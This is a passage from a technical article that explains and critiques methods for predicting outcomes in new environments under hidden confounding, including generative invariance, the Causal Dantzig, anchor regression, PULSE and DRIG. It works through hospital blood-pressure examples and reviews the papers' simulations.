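The equivalence also provides a partial test of the assumptions. With one covariate and an intercept, two hospitals determine the line, and a third can be checked against it. A hospital with a mean blood pressure of 150 should have a mean eGFR of 68. If it is 74 in a large sample, either the noise averages differ between the hospitals or the effect isn't the same straight line everywhere. Econometricians call this a test of overidentifying restrictions. It only detects hospitals that don't fit a common line, so it misses any violation that puts them all on the same wrong line.

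### Which variables must still be exogenous?

β̂ is right in large samples only if the noise has the same average in every training environment. The method therefore doesn't assume that the covariates are exogenous, but like any instrumental-variable method, it still assumes that the environment label is.

García Meixide and Ríos Insua changed how they describe the method's assumptions, but not the estimator. The first title of their 2024 paper described causal extrapolation "without exogeneity". In the 2025 version, they write that the method relies "only on classical instrumental variable (IV) conditions". These are the usual requirements for an instrument, which here is the environment label.

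The new description is more accurate, but the word "only" is too strong. The predictions also require K to be constant, which the instrument conditions don't guarantee. Suppose doctors in hospital B halve each patient's distance from a blood pressure of 120, and the hospitals are otherwise alike. Mean blood pressure falls from 140 to 130, the label is a valid instrument, and β̂ is correctly −0.2. But K is −60 in hospital A and −30 in hospital B. With equally many patients in each, K̂ is the average, −45, which is wrong for both.

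Once β̂ is known, the analyst can check for this problem by computing K separately in each training environment and comparing the results. This comparison is not possible for the target environment. The noise must also have the same mean there as in training, since a different mean would shift every prediction by the same amount.

An exogenous label is much more credible in some settings than in others. García Meixide and Ríos Insua name smoking, aspirin use, sex and diabetes as omitted confounders in their application. All of these can vary between places, and if smoking is more common near one clinic than another, the clinic label is endogenous. SPRINT recorded several of these variables, so anyone with the data can compare their averages across clinics before treating the label as an instrument. The trial also assigned its two blood-pressure targets at random, which makes the assignment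 unrelated to diet or smoking. For pressures measured after treatment began, it is therefore a more credible instrument than the clinic, although the drugs might affect the kidneys directly rather than only through blood pressure.

### A failure that the training data cannot show

An endogenous label can leave no trace in the data, however many environments there are. Suppose that

X = U + N and Y = X − 2U + M,

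where U, N and M are independent of each other, each has variance 1, and we observe only X and Y. The causal coefficient is +1. U is a hidden confounder, because it raises X and directly lowers Y. N affects Y only through X.

In the first training environment, all three hidden variables average zero. In the second, U averages 4 and nothing else changes, so mean X rises from 0 to 4 and mean Y falls from 0 to 4 − 8 = −4. Generative invariance computes the slope between the points (0, 0) and (4, −4), which is −1.

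There is no lack of fit to warn the analyst, because we can rewrite the second equation. Since U = X − N, it is also true that

Y = −X + 2N + M.

As a structural equation, this has β = −1 and a noise term 2N + M, which has mean zero, the same variance and the same K in both environments. Here N is the hidden confounder, and U is the part of X whose average differs between environments. This model satisfies every assumption of generative invariance and describes the same observable data as the true model. A third or fourth training environment with a different average of U would lie on the same line, so the test of overidentifying restrictions would still pass.

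Now suppose that the mean covariate in the target is 8. There are two simple ways in which this could have happened.

| What changed in the target | True mean response | Prediction with β̂ = −1 | Prediction with the true β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| U averages 8 | −8 | −8 | 8 |
| N averages 8 | 8 | −8 | 8 |

If U has moved, generative invariance is correct, even though it has the wrong sign for the causal effect. If N has moved, its predictions are 16 too low on average. We can't tell the two cases apart from the target covariates, because adding 8 to U has exactly the same effect on X as adding 8 to N.

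The correction with K doesn't help either. The method estimates K̂ = 2, and the variance of X is 2, so for any covariate value x it predicts −x + (x − 8) = −8. Its mean squared error is 3 in the first case, the lowest any linear predictor can reach there, and 259 in the second.

Accurate prediction depends less on whether β̂ is causal than on whether the target differs from the training environments for the same reason that they differ from each other. If the training hospitals differ in diet, the method estimates how average kidney function changes when average diet changes, and it can extend that pattern to a hospital with an even saltier diet, but it will fail in a hospital with a new prescribing policy. If the training hospitals instead differ in their prescribing policies and the target differs in diet, β̂ is causal but the prediction is wrong.

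A problem is easier to notice when the training environments conflict. A third environment in which N averages 4 would have a mean X of 4 and a mean Y of +4, which contradicts the second environment. With equal sample sizes, two-stage least squares would return a slope of zero, but the line would fit the three averages poorly, which would show that something is wrong.

### The Causal Dantzig

Several environments provide more information than differences in means. The Causal Dantzig of Rothenhäusler and colleagues assumes that K is constant, which they call inner-product invariance, and uses this assumption to estimate β itself.

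With one covariate, each environment satisfies

Cov(X, Y) = βv + K,

where v is the variance of X in that environment. If K is constant, it disappears when we subtract one environment from another:

β = difference in Cov(X, Y) / difference in v.

Suppose two hospitals have the same mean blood pressure, variances of 200 and 300, and K = −60. The covariances between blood pressure and eGFR are −100 and −120. Dividing the difference in covariances by the difference in variances gives β = −20/100 = −0.2. Two-stage least squares could not estimate β here because the mean blood pressures are equal.

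With several covariates, the differences become a matrix and a vector, and β is the matrix's inverse times the vector. Two environments can then be enough for any number of covariates, instead of p + 1, if the difference between their covariance matrices is invertible. If one of the environments has no added shift, Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that β is identified exactly when every covariate receives a shift of its own in at least one other environment. They warn that this becomes unrealistic when there are many covariates.

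One simulated example had three covariates, two of which were effects of the response, and a hidden confounder. The two environments had equal means, but the noise entering the covariates had variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other. From 1,000 observations in each environment, the method estimated coefficients of −0.04, 1.00 and 0.03, where the true values were 0, 1 and 0.

Another simulation compared the Causal Dantzig with invariant causal prediction with confounding present. The Causal Dantzig's 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficient in 93 to 96% of runs. For invariant causal prediction, the share fell from 92% with 50 observations to 30% with 1,000, even though Rothenhäusler and colleagues left out the runs in which that method rejected every model. However, the Causal Dantzig's intervals averaged about 66 in length with 50 observations, which is too wide to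 be useful, and 0.18 with 1,000.

Means are usually easier to estimate than covariances. When the environments were designed to differ in their means, the mean squared error with 20 observations per environment was 0.46 for the Causal Dantzig and 0.07 for instrumental variables. With 100 observations per environment, both errors were about 0.01.

### Means or covariances?

Two-stage least squares requires the noise to have the same average in both hospitals, but K can differ. The Causal Dantzig requires K to be the same, but if there are two hospitals and the estimate is computed from covariances, the average noise can differ. Suppose again that hospital A has a mean blood pressure of 140, a variance of 200 and K = −60.

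| Hospital B | β from means | β from covariances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean 130, everything else as in A | −0.2 | No estimate |
| Variance 300, everything else as in A | No estimate | −0.2 |
| Doctors halve each patient's distance from 120 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Mean 130, variance 300, and less salt raises the average noise by 3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Only the estimate from means is right in the third row, where K changes, and only the estimate from covariances is right in the last row, where the label is endogenous. The last row comes closest to dropping exogeneity of the label. But predicting the level of eGFR in a third hospital would also require knowing the average noise there, which β and K don't provide.

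In its general form, the Causal Dantzig uses average products, such as the average of X², instead of variances and covariances, so the choice of zero point matters again. With the raw blood pressures and eGFR values from the first row, it would return +0.16. Rothenhäusler and colleagues recommend first subtracting the average of the environment means, so that the method can still use changes in the mean. This doesn't work with only two environments, because both means end up equally far from zero and their squares cancel, leaving only the variances and covariances.

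García Meixide and Ríos Insua argue that their estimator remains precise when the environments have equal variances, a case where the Causal Dantzig fails. They illustrate this with two environments that also have equal means, far from zero. All the information about β then comes from the origin, so once the model has an intercept, their estimator doesn't exist in this case either.

Long and colleagues put two-stage least squares and the Causal Dantzig into one framework. Two-stage least squares requires the environment label to be uncorrelated with the remainder Y − βᵀX, while the Causal Dantzig requires it to be uncorrelated with the product of that remainder and each covariate. The shared framework lets them replace the label with a continuous variable and impose both conditions at once in what they call a Hybrid estimator.

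The Hybrid can succeed where each method alone fails. Suppose hospital B differs from hospital A in the mean of blood pressure and the variance of body mass index. The means give one equation for the two unknown effects, and the covariances identify only the effect of body mass index. Together, the means and covariances identify both effects from two hospitals, whereas generative invariance would need three. Generative invariance already assumes both conditions, but it leaves information unused because it uses the constant K for prediction and not to estimate β.

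The economist Arthur Lewbel had earlier used exogenous variables to estimate effects from differences in variance. Rothenhäusler and colleagues write that they instead work directly with the endogenous covariates. Long and colleagues show that the two estimators are identical for certain choices of Lewbel's exogenous variable. The environment label takes the place of that variable, much as it takes the place of the instrument in generative invariance.

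Agreement between means and covariances is some evidence that β̂ is causal, but not proof. In the example with U and N, suppose the second training environment changes the mean of U and raises its variance from 1 to 3. The variance of X then rises from 2 to 4, and its covariance with Y falls from 0 to −2. The Causal Dantzig and two-stage least squares both return −1, although the causal effect is still +1.

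## How accurate has generative invariance been in tests?

García Meixide and Ríos Insua first posted their paper in February 2024 and last revised it in March 2025. They ran all the tests below themselves. In the simulations, they chose β and K, so the results show how the method performs when its assumptions hold or when one fails in a known way. The two main applications to real data are harder to interpret.

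The causal line is a useful benchmark. If generative invariance beats least squares but not the causal line, the correction with K has not improved the predictions. Several of the tests leave out this comparison.

### Simulations with a constant K

García Meixide and Ríos Insua compared generative invariance with DRIG, a regression whose tuning parameter γ sets how large a shift it guards against. They used four covariates and an intercept, with 200 observations from each of six training environments. The means and covariance matrices of the covariates varied at random between environments, while β and K stayed fixed. They applied both methods to 100 new environments with shifts of increasing strength. Averaged over 100 repetitions, generative invariance had a lower error than DRIG at every shift strength and for all six values of γ, from 0 to 100.

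They call this design unfavourable to their method because nothing guarantees that the random means span the covariate space. But six random mean vectors, each with a 1 added for the intercept, span the five dimensions with probability one, so the design meets the method's conditions. The design also sets the noise variance so that the formula with the correct β and K has a mean squared error of exactly 1 in every environment. The causal line's error would be 1 + KᵀΣ⁻¹K, which can't exceed 16.6 for the K they chose and falls towards 1 as the covariates vary more. DRIG with γ = 100 should come close to the causal line, so any error above the causal line's reflects errors in DRIG's estimate of β, not the value of using K.

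Another simulation tested the generator, which produces whole distributions of responses. García Meixide and Ríos Insua measured the *energy distance* between generated and real data, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With one covariate and normally distributed data, the distance for generative invariance stayed close to zero for all shifts. Least squares with added noise got steadily worse as the shift grew. The causal line with added noise did worse than least squares when the target resembled the training data, as the theory predicts.

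This result mainly confirms that the estimates are precise enough, because the generator is exactly right for normal data when β, K and σ² are correct. The comparison may also exaggerate the other two generators' errors. Their printed formulas multiply the random draw by the residual variance instead of the standard deviation. If the code did the same, the responses they generated had the wrong spread for a reason unrelated to confounding.

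### Against instruments and the Causal Dantzig

We learn more about K from the comparison with instrumental variables. García Meixide and Ríos Insua copied a simulation from the Causal Dantzig paper, in which the mean of a single covariate barely differs between environments but its spread differs a lot. Instruments are therefore weak, while the large difference in spread helps the Causal Dantzig, which estimates β from differences in covariances. The table gives the median prediction error over 1,000 replications, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

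| Sample size | Instruments | Causal Dantzig | Generative invariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 14.1 (7.0–51.8) | 34.5 (10.5–417.6) | 12.6 (6.6–43.2) |
| 500 | 7.3 (5.5–12.9) | 12.8 (7.0–45.5) | 6.8 (5.5–11.2) |
| 1,000 | 6.0 (5.2–8.6) | 9.1 (5.9–22.4) | 5.8 (5.2–7.9) |

Generative invariance has the lowest median in every row, but its lead over instruments shrinks from 11% to 3% as the sample grows. If both methods treat the intercept the same way, they have the same β̂ and differ only because of K̂. The lower quartiles are equal at the two larger sample sizes, which suggests that the correction helps little in this target even when the estimates are good.

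The larger lead in small samples probably has another cause. K̂ is estimated from what β̂ leaves unexplained, so if β̂ is too high by chance, K̂ is too low, and the two errors partly cancel in the prediction. This cancellation helps most when β̂ is imprecise, as it tends to be in small samples.

The Causal Dantzig's poor results are more surprising. García Meixide and Ríos Insua point out that a setting can be favourable for estimating β without being favourable for prediction. They are right, because the best slope for prediction in the target is β + K/v rather than β. But an upper quartile of 417.6 means that many of the Causal Dantzig's slopes were far from both values.

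### A test with a misspecified model

García Meixide and Ríos Insua also ran a simulation in which five of the ten covariates were causes of the response and the other five were its effects. They used 11 training environments, the minimum for ten covariates and an intercept, and let the standard deviation of the response's noise vary by a factor of up to two. They repeated this with 1,000 random sets of coefficients.

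The method can still work when some covariates are effects of Y, because Y = βᵀX + ε can still hold and additive shifts still leave K unchanged. A problem arises when the variance of ε also changes between environments. If a covariate equals bY plus unrelated noise, and nothing else links it to ε, then its covariance with ε is b × Var(ε). Doubling the standard deviation of ε quadruples this entry of K. The estimate of β remains valid because ε still averages zero in every environment, but the method then applies an average K to a target environment whose K is different.

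The results are presented as scatter plots. Each point is one run, with the error of generative invariance on the horizontal axis and the other method's error on the vertical axis. The other method had the lower error in runs under the diagonal, so the percentages labeled "under diag" are losses for generative invariance, though they are easy to mistake for wins. The table converts them into wins.

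| Compared with | How the other method works | Runs won by generative invariance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SrcPool | Least squares on all training data | 88.3% |
| DIPweigh | Matches the distributions of training and target covariates after projecting them | 95.5% |
| CIP | Looks for combinations of covariates that behave the same way, given the response, in all training environments | 88.3% |
| CIRMweigh | Combines DIP and CIP | 78.7% |
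| CIRM oracle | The same, but knows which covariates are causes | 86.2% |

DIP and both versions of CIRM also use unlabelled target data, so generative invariance has no information advantage over them. This makes the experiment the fairest of the comparisons with other methods. Generative invariance beat the strongest of the three in 79% of runs, which is a good result, but the win rate doesn't show how much lower its errors were. The axes for pooled least squares reach only about 0.015, and García Meixide and Ríos Insua give no average errors. Oddly, the oracle, which has extra knowledge, did worse against generative invariance than the version without it.

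### Predicting cardiovascular risk in SPRINT

The kidney example from SPRINT is only an illustration. It plots predictions for one hospital but doesn't report their errors. The main application, which predicts ten-year cardiovascular risk from age, blood pressure and body mass index, does report errors.

SPRINT had 102 clinical sites. García Meixide and Ríos Insua reserved for testing the ten whose covariates differed most from those of the other sites, and trained on the 19 remaining sites with more than 100 participants. They fitted generative invariance to each of the 100 four-site sets with the largest determinants, then kept the best 50 and averaged their predictions. Least squares and DRIG each used all 19 sites in a single fit. The median errors across the ten test sites were:

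| Method | Median mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Least squares | 36.05 |
| DRIG, γ = 0.05 | 34.91 |
| DRIG, γ = 0.1 | 34.49 |
| DRIG, γ = 0.3 | 34.98 |
| DRIG, γ = 0.5 | 35.77 |
| Generative invariance | 32.43 |

Generative invariance's error is 10% lower than that of least squares and 6% lower than that of the best DRIG setting. In terms of risk, this is a typical error of about 5.7 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for least squares and 5.9 for DRIG. The comparison is demanding because the test sites were chosen to be unusual, and DRIG had an advantage because its γ was picked by its performance on those sites. But the test used only ten sites, and García Meixide and Ríos Insua don't report on how many of them generative invariance did best or how much the errors varied.

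The experiment also can't show that the gain comes from modelling confounding. Generative invariance used the covariates of the test sites, which the other two methods ignored, and the experiment included no domain-adaptation methods that can use them. Averaging 50 fits usually lowers the error of any unstable estimator. Averaging the causal line over the same 50 fits would have separated the effect of K from the effect of averaging.

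García Meixide and Ríos Insua chose those 50 by ranking the fits with a criterion derived from their variance formula for β̂. That formula is wrong even for one covariate and one environment. Two-stage least squares on all 19 sites would have avoided the selection and let them test whether the sites' averages fit a common line.

The response variable is also a problem, because it is the Framingham risk score rather than an observed illness. A formula computes this score from age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. These inputs include three of the four hidden confounders that García Meixide and Ríos Insua name; the fourth is aspirin use. The task is therefore to reconstruct a calculation from some of its inputs, not to predict who will have a heart attack.

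This makes the test easier in one respect, because smoking raises the score by the same rule at every site, whereas its effect on actual disease might differ between sites. K can still vary, because it also depends on how closely smoking is associated with age and blood pressure at each site. García Meixide and Ríos Insua could also have checked the estimated effect of blood pressure against the known formula, which is rarely possible with real data. They compare only predictions, which can be accurate even if β̂ isn't causal.

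### Prediction intervals from a Bayesian version

The original method gives confidence intervals for β but none for predictions. To add them, García Meixide and Ríos Insua developed a Bayesian version, which starts from a *prior* distribution for the unknown coefficients and updates it with the data to obtain a *posterior* distribution. In training environment z, the model is

Y = bᵀX + cᵀ(X − μ_z) + normal noise,

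where b and c have the same roles as in the original regression. The covariates are normal around the environment mean μ_z, and these means themselves come from a common normal distribution. The coefficients b and c have normal priors centred on zero. The width of these priors is also estimated, which makes the model similar to ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls coefficients towards zero.

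A standard simulation algorithm then draws thousands of coefficient values from the posterior. For each draw, the analyst computes the best line in the target from the target covariates' mean and covariance matrix, and adds random noise to the line's prediction. The middle 95% of these values form the prediction interval.

The added noise should have variance σ² − KᵀΣ⁻¹K, where Σ is the target's covariance matrix, as García Meixide and Ríos Insua derive. But the code, as they describe it, uses the regression model's noise parameter, which is the residual variance in training. In the earlier example with K = 1 and σ² = 2, the residual variance is 1 in training and 1.75 in the target, so intervals based on the training value would cover only 86% of target responses instead of 95%.

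In simulations, coverage was nevertheless close to 95%. Hidden confounders affected the covariates and the response in the same way in every environment, and the target had different means and covariates that varied more. The table shows the share of target responses inside the nominal 95% intervals, averaged over 24 runs, first for least squares and then for the Bayesian version.

| Total training observations | 2 covariates | 5 covariates | 10 covariates |
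| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.88 / 0.96 | 0.85 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.83 / 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 / 0.95 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.94 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.94 | 0.80 / 0.95 |

The Bayesian version's worst result, 0.90, occurs with 200 observations and ten covariates, where the data come from 11 environments with about 19 observations each. Least squares doesn't improve with more data, because a larger sample only narrows its uncertainty around the wrong line.

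However, coverage can't show whether K is useful, because an interval of the right width around the causal line also covers 95% if the distribution of ε is the same in the target. The benefit of K is a narrower interval, with the width falling from 5.5 to 5.2 in the small example. García Meixide and Ríos Insua don't report the widths in these simulations or the coverage of the causal line.

### When the environments barely differ

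When the environment means are linearly dependent or nearly so, the Bayesian version still returns an answer, unlike the original estimator, because the prior supplies information that the data lack. García Meixide and Ríos Insua show this with one covariate, one environment and no intercept, by moving the covariate's mean towards zero. As the mean shrinks, the data provide less information about β, and its posterior moves towards the prior mean of zero.

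They see this as an advantage over exploding variances. It does avoid numerical failure, but the result then depends on the priors for all the coefficients, including the intercept. Suppose hospitals A and B both have a mean blood pressure of 140, a mean eGFR of 70 and a slope of −0.5 within the hospital. With plenty of data, we learn only that

a + 140b = 70 and b + c = −0.5,

where a is the intercept. The true values a = 98, b = −0.2 and c = −0.3 fit, but so do a = 0, b = 0.5 and c = −1. If all three coefficients have independent normal priors with mean zero and standard deviation 10, the prior strongly favours the second set because its intercept is much closer to zero. The posterior for the causal coefficient is then centred on +0.50 with a standard deviation of only 0.07. It has the wrong sign and looks precise.

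This is the same line through the origin that caused trouble for the original method with a single environment. García Meixide and Ríos Insua add the intercept as a column of ones, and their prior, as written, treats it like any other coefficient. Subtracting the overall means from blood pressure and eGFR first would solve the problem. With the same prior, the posterior for b would then be centred on −0.25 with a standard deviation of about 7, which correctly reflects that the data contain almost no information about b.

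The same detail matters in the simulation with K = −0.25, where the best line through the target data sloped downward. As described in the paper, its single training environment has a covariate with mean zero, so the data couldn't identify β. Yet the posterior was centred on the correct value of 1, and the intervals covered 96% of the 200 target responses. The least-squares slope of 0.94 implies that the covariate's mean was about 2, not zero, and the true line had no intercept.

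The paper also claims that the posterior approaches the true coefficients exponentially fast as observations and environments accumulate. This can't be right for coefficients that can take any value, because the paper measures distance by total variation, which always equals 1 between a continuous distribution and a single point. The paper's other large-sample result, that the posterior becomes approximately normal, gives the usual rate, at which quadrupling the data halves the posterior's width.

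### Body mass index in Spain

García Meixide and Ríos Insua applied the Bayesian version to a proprietary dataset on lifestyle and body mass index. They trained it on Spain's coastal mainland provinces and predicted body mass index in Madrid from covariates such as alcohol consumption, smoking, sleep and physical activity. They left out sex, cholesterol and glucose so that these would act as hidden confounders. They found that the 95% intervals covered 95% of the responses in Madrid, but they did not report coverage for least squares or the causal line.

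The province serves as the instrument, so it must affect body mass index only through the measured lifestyle factors. Differences in diet between the coast and Madrid could violate this assumption. Cholesterol and glucose are also doubtful confounders, since excess weight can raise both.

They also used the posterior to look for causes. Their rule selects a covariate if fewer than a fraction α of the posterior draws of its coefficient have the less common sign. With α = 0.05 and an accurate posterior, this would select an irrelevant covariate about 10% of the time, twice as often as the usual 5% significance test. The rule selected only physical activity, while least squares also found a significant association for former smokers.

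García Meixide and Ríos Insua count the omission of former smokers as a success because they consider the association a correlation, not a causal effect. But they also suggest that the association may arise because people eat more out of anxiety after they quit, which would be a causal effect of quitting on weight. A posterior may also include zero only because it is too wide to show an effect, which is likely when the provinces' average lifestyles are similar.

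## What can be guaranteed when only the size of the shift is bounded?

Generative invariance needs covariates from the target environment. If hospital C hasn't sent any, the analyst doesn't know their mean or variance, but may still be willing to bound how far these are from the training values. Several methods use such a bound to choose the line whose largest error, over all shifts up to that size, is as small as possible.

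### A bound in place of target data

Take the small example again, with β = 1, K = 1, a noise variance of 2 and a training variance of 1, and measure the covariate from its training mean so that its average is zero. Suppose the target adds an independent quantity with mean zero and a variance of at most 3. The target variance v then lies between 1 and 4. A line through the origin with slope b has a mean squared error of

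2 − 2(b − 1) + (b − 1)²v.

This error never falls as v rises, so the worst case for every slope is v = 4. At v = 4, the error is smallest when the slope b is 1.25.

| Predictor | Slope | Error at v = 1 | Error at v = 4 | Error at v = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares from training | 2 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Guard against added variance up to 3 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.75 | 2.5 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
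| Formula that uses the target's v | 1 + 1/v | 1 | 1.75 | 1.94 |

At v = 4 the second and fourth rows agree, because β + K/v is then 1.25, so the bound can replace the unlabelled target data without loss of accuracy. The bound doesn't have to be very accurate either. A slope of 1.25 predicts better than least squares when v is above 1.6, and better than the causal coefficient when v is below 8, twice the variance the analyst planned for.

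A bound is a much poorer substitute for target covariates when the mean shifts. Suppose every covariate in the target is 1.73 higher and the variance is still 1. The average of X² is again 4, so the slope of 1.25 again has an error of 1.75. An analyst with target covariates could move the line to the new mean and get an error of 1. An analyst who knows only the size of the shift can't tell whether the covariates went up or down, and so has to leave the line where it is.

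Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, point out that target covariates, if available, can supply the bound. The right bound is the increase in the average of X² from training to target, which is 4 − 1 = 3 here. The paper instead uses the target average itself, which would be 4, and this counts the training variance twice and gives a slope of 1.2.

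### Anchor regression

We found the slope of 1.25 from β and K. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) gets the same kind of line without estimating either. It uses an *anchor*, an exogenous variable that makes the training data heterogeneous. Here the anchor is the hospital label.

Let R = Y − bX be the residual for slope b, with X and Y measured from their overall means. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

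average of (R − the hospital's mean R)² + γ × average of (the hospital's mean R)².

The first term is the error within hospitals, and the second penalises residuals that differ on average between hospitals. When γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is least squares on the pooled data. As γ grows, the solution approaches two-stage least squares, which uses only the hospital means. When γ = 0, the method compares patients only with others in the same hospital.

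In the kidney example, suppose hospitals A and B have equally many patients. Their mean pressures are 5 mmHg above and below the midpoint of 135, and the slope is −0.2 − 60/(200 + 25γ).

| γ | Slope | Largest shift in mean pressure covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.50 | none |
| 1 | −0.47 | 5 mmHg |
| 8 | −0.35 | 14 mmHg |
| 25 | −0.27 | 25 mmHg |
| grows without limit | −0.20 | any |

The last column follows from the main theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, which can be derived simply in this case. If a new hospital's mean pressure is d away from the midpoint, its mean residual is (β − b)d, which adds (β − b)²d² to the squared error within hospitals. Among all shifts with d² ≤ 25γ, the largest possible addition is 25γ(β − b)². The factor 25(β − b)² is the average squared mean residual in the two training hospitals, so the objective equals the worst-case error for every slope b.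 The slope that minimises the objective therefore also minimises the worst-case error.

Hospital C's mean of 160 is 25 mmHg from the midpoint, so γ = 25 is just large enough to cover it. The mean squared error there is 95.6, compared with 126.7 for pooled least squares and 100 for the causal line. The formula that uses hospital C's own blood pressures has an error of 82.

γ can also be interpreted without a worst case. Suppose hospital effects are normally distributed and the new hospital comes from the same distribution. The mean residual of a random hospital is then normal, and its square is the average squared mean residual times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, whose 95th percentile is 3.84. Setting γ = 3.84 therefore minimises the error that only 5% of hospitals exceed. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for normal data.

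The objective uses squared error, which doesn't suit every medical outcome. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (Kook, Sick and Bühlmann, 2021) extends the method to ordered categories, such as stages of kidney disease, and to censored responses, such as survival times of patients who are still alive when a study ends. It replaces the squared error with a likelihood and penalises the correlation between the anchor and a more general type of residual.

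### What the anchor may affect

Unlike an instrument, an anchor may act directly on the response and on the hidden confounder, so the method no longer recovers β, even as γ grows without limit.

The guarantee still holds because it concerns the residual rather than the causal coefficient. Suppose again that people near hospital B eat less salt and their noise term averages 3 points higher than at A, which makes the slope between the hospitals −0.5, the same as within them. Anchor regression then returns −0.5 for every γ, although the causal effect is −0.2. A third hospital differs from A in the same way as B does, but twice as much, so its mean pressure is 120 and its noise averages 6 points higher than at A. Its true mean eGFR is 80, as the anchor regression line predicts, and the mean squared error stays at 82. A line with the true causal slope through the training averages would have a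 mean squared error of about 120.

This protection covers only shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the training data. If a hospital lowers blood pressure through a new prescribing policy and its patients eat the same as those in hospital A, the slope of −0.5 fails as before. The theorem also requires the system to be linear and the shift to be independent of the system's noise.

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler et al.) claims in its abstract that if anchor regression and least squares give the same answer, the relationship between covariates and response is unconfounded. The hospital example contradicts this, because the two methods agree exactly and salt still confounds the relationship. The claim therefore needs a further condition that rules out such coincidences.

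The method weakens the exogeneity assumption but still requires that nothing in the system causes the anchor. The hospital label would violate this requirement if hospital B were a referral centre that admits people because their kidneys are failing, since the response would then influence the label.

### K-class estimators and PULSE

Economists had been using this family of estimators since 1958 under another name. *K-class estimators* have a parameter κ, which has nothing to do with the confounding covariance K. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* shows that for κ between 0 and 1 they minimise

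least-squares loss + κ/(1 − κ) × two-stage least-squares loss.

This is the anchor objective with γ = 1/(1 − κ), so κ = 0.75 corresponds to γ = 4. Econometricians introduced these estimators to estimate causal coefficients, and usually let κ approach 1 as the sample grows. The connection to anchor regression gives a reason to keep κ fixed below 1, since the estimator then minimizes the worst-case error over shifts of limited size.

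PULSE, short for "p-uncorrelated least squares estimator", chooses the penalty from the training data. It minimizes squared error among the coefficients for which a test doesn't reject zero correlation between the anchor and the residual. In simulations, its estimates varied less than those of two-stage least squares, and it did better than other estimators in several settings with weak instruments.

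However, PULSE's penalty depends on the sample size, not on the shift the analyst expects. Suppose the samples from hospitals A and B match the population figures exactly, and the test uses the 5% level. With fewer than about 90 patients per hospital, the test can't reject the least-squares slope of −0.47, so PULSE returns it. With 1,000 patients per hospital, PULSE returns −0.28, which corresponds to a γ of about 21. With still more data, it approaches the causal slope. This is sensible for estimating β, but the size of the shift at hospital C doesn't depend on how many patients the other hospitals enrolled.

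### DRIG

Anchor regression learns only from differences in means. If two training environments have equal means and different variances, the penalty term is zero for every slope, and the method returns pooled least squares for every positive γ. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, designed DRIG (distributional robustness via invariant gradients), the method from the SPRINT comparison, to use variances as well. It minimises

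error in the reference environment + γ × weighted average of (error in each environment − error in the reference environment).

The *reference environment* is the one with the smallest shifts. At γ = 0, DRIG is least squares in that environment alone, and at γ = 1 it is least squares on the pooled data. With two environments, it approaches the Causal Dantzig as γ grows.

In the small example, let the reference environment have a covariate variance of 1 and a second environment a variance of 3, with equal means and equal weights. For slope b, the error in the second environment exceeds that in the reference by 2(b − 1)². The objective is therefore

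2 − 2(b − 1) + (1 + γ)(b − 1)²,

and the minimum is at b = 1 + 1/(1 + γ). Setting γ = 3 gives the slope of 1.25 from the start of this section. Anchor regression would give 1.5, whose error is 2 at a target variance of 4 and 5 at a variance of 16.

The guarantee has the same form as anchor regression's. Let S₀ be the matrix of average squares and products of the noise in the covariates and response in the reference environment, and let D be the weighted average of the amounts by which the other environments' matrices exceed S₀. DRIG minimises the worst error over all targets whose matrix is at most S₀ + γD. If a target's matrix equals this limit, DRIG is the best linear predictor there, just as 1.25 is best at a variance of 4. Shen and colleagues use unlabelled target data, when available, to choose γ and the weights so that the limit fits the target's covariates.

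Because the matrix includes the response's noise, the guarantee also covers some changes in the response and in the hidden confounders. But it requires a reference environment whose matrix is no larger than the others in any direction. This condition is restrictive when confounding changes. If K differs between two environments and the noise variance doesn't, neither of them can be the reference. This happens when doctors in one hospital halve each patient's distance from a target pressure. An analyst can check the condition, because it holds for the noise exactly when it holds for the observed covariates and responses. Shen and colleagues also give a weaker version of the condition, in which one group of environments has clearly smaller shifts than the rest.

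DRIG was tested on human cells in which experimenters had altered the activity of single genes. The task was to predict the expression of one of the ten most highly expressed genes from the other nine. The training data had 11,485 unaltered cells and ten environments of 100 to 500 cells, each with an intervention on one of the ten genes. In every test environment, the intervention was on a gene outside the ten, so it acted as a change in a hidden variable.

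DRIG's worst error across 50 test environments fell as γ rose from 0 and levelled off at around γ = 5. Anchor regression showed the same pattern but generally had larger worst-case errors, which suggests that the interventions changed variances as well as means. Group DRO, which minimises the error in the worst training environment, did worse than both. The comparison with least squares is less informative, because Shen and colleagues picked the 50 environments, out of hundreds, in which least squares on the unaltered cells had done worst, and almost any other method would look better on those.

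A second test was to predict the heart rates of intensive-care patients, using 784 patients from four regions of the United States for training and 67 from a Boston hospital for testing. DRIG had lower errors than anchor regression and group DRO, neither of which improved on pooled least squares. None of the four regions met the condition for a reference environment, so the guarantee didn't apply. The test set was also small and came from a single hospital.

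### Shifts in directions never seen in training

Suppose we add body mass index to blood pressure as a covariate, and the two training hospitals differ only in mean blood pressure. Two hospitals are then too few for generative invariance, but anchor regression still works if the target also differs only in blood pressure. More generally, Kostin and colleagues prove that under additive shifts, the best worst-case predictor is identified whenever the target shifts only in directions that the training environments cover, even if β is not identified.

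If body mass index shifts as well, the worst-case error is only *partly identified*, because the training data are compatible with many values of β and each implies a different worst-case error. Kostin and colleagues propose minimising the largest of these errors, which guards against both the least favourable shift and the least favourable β.

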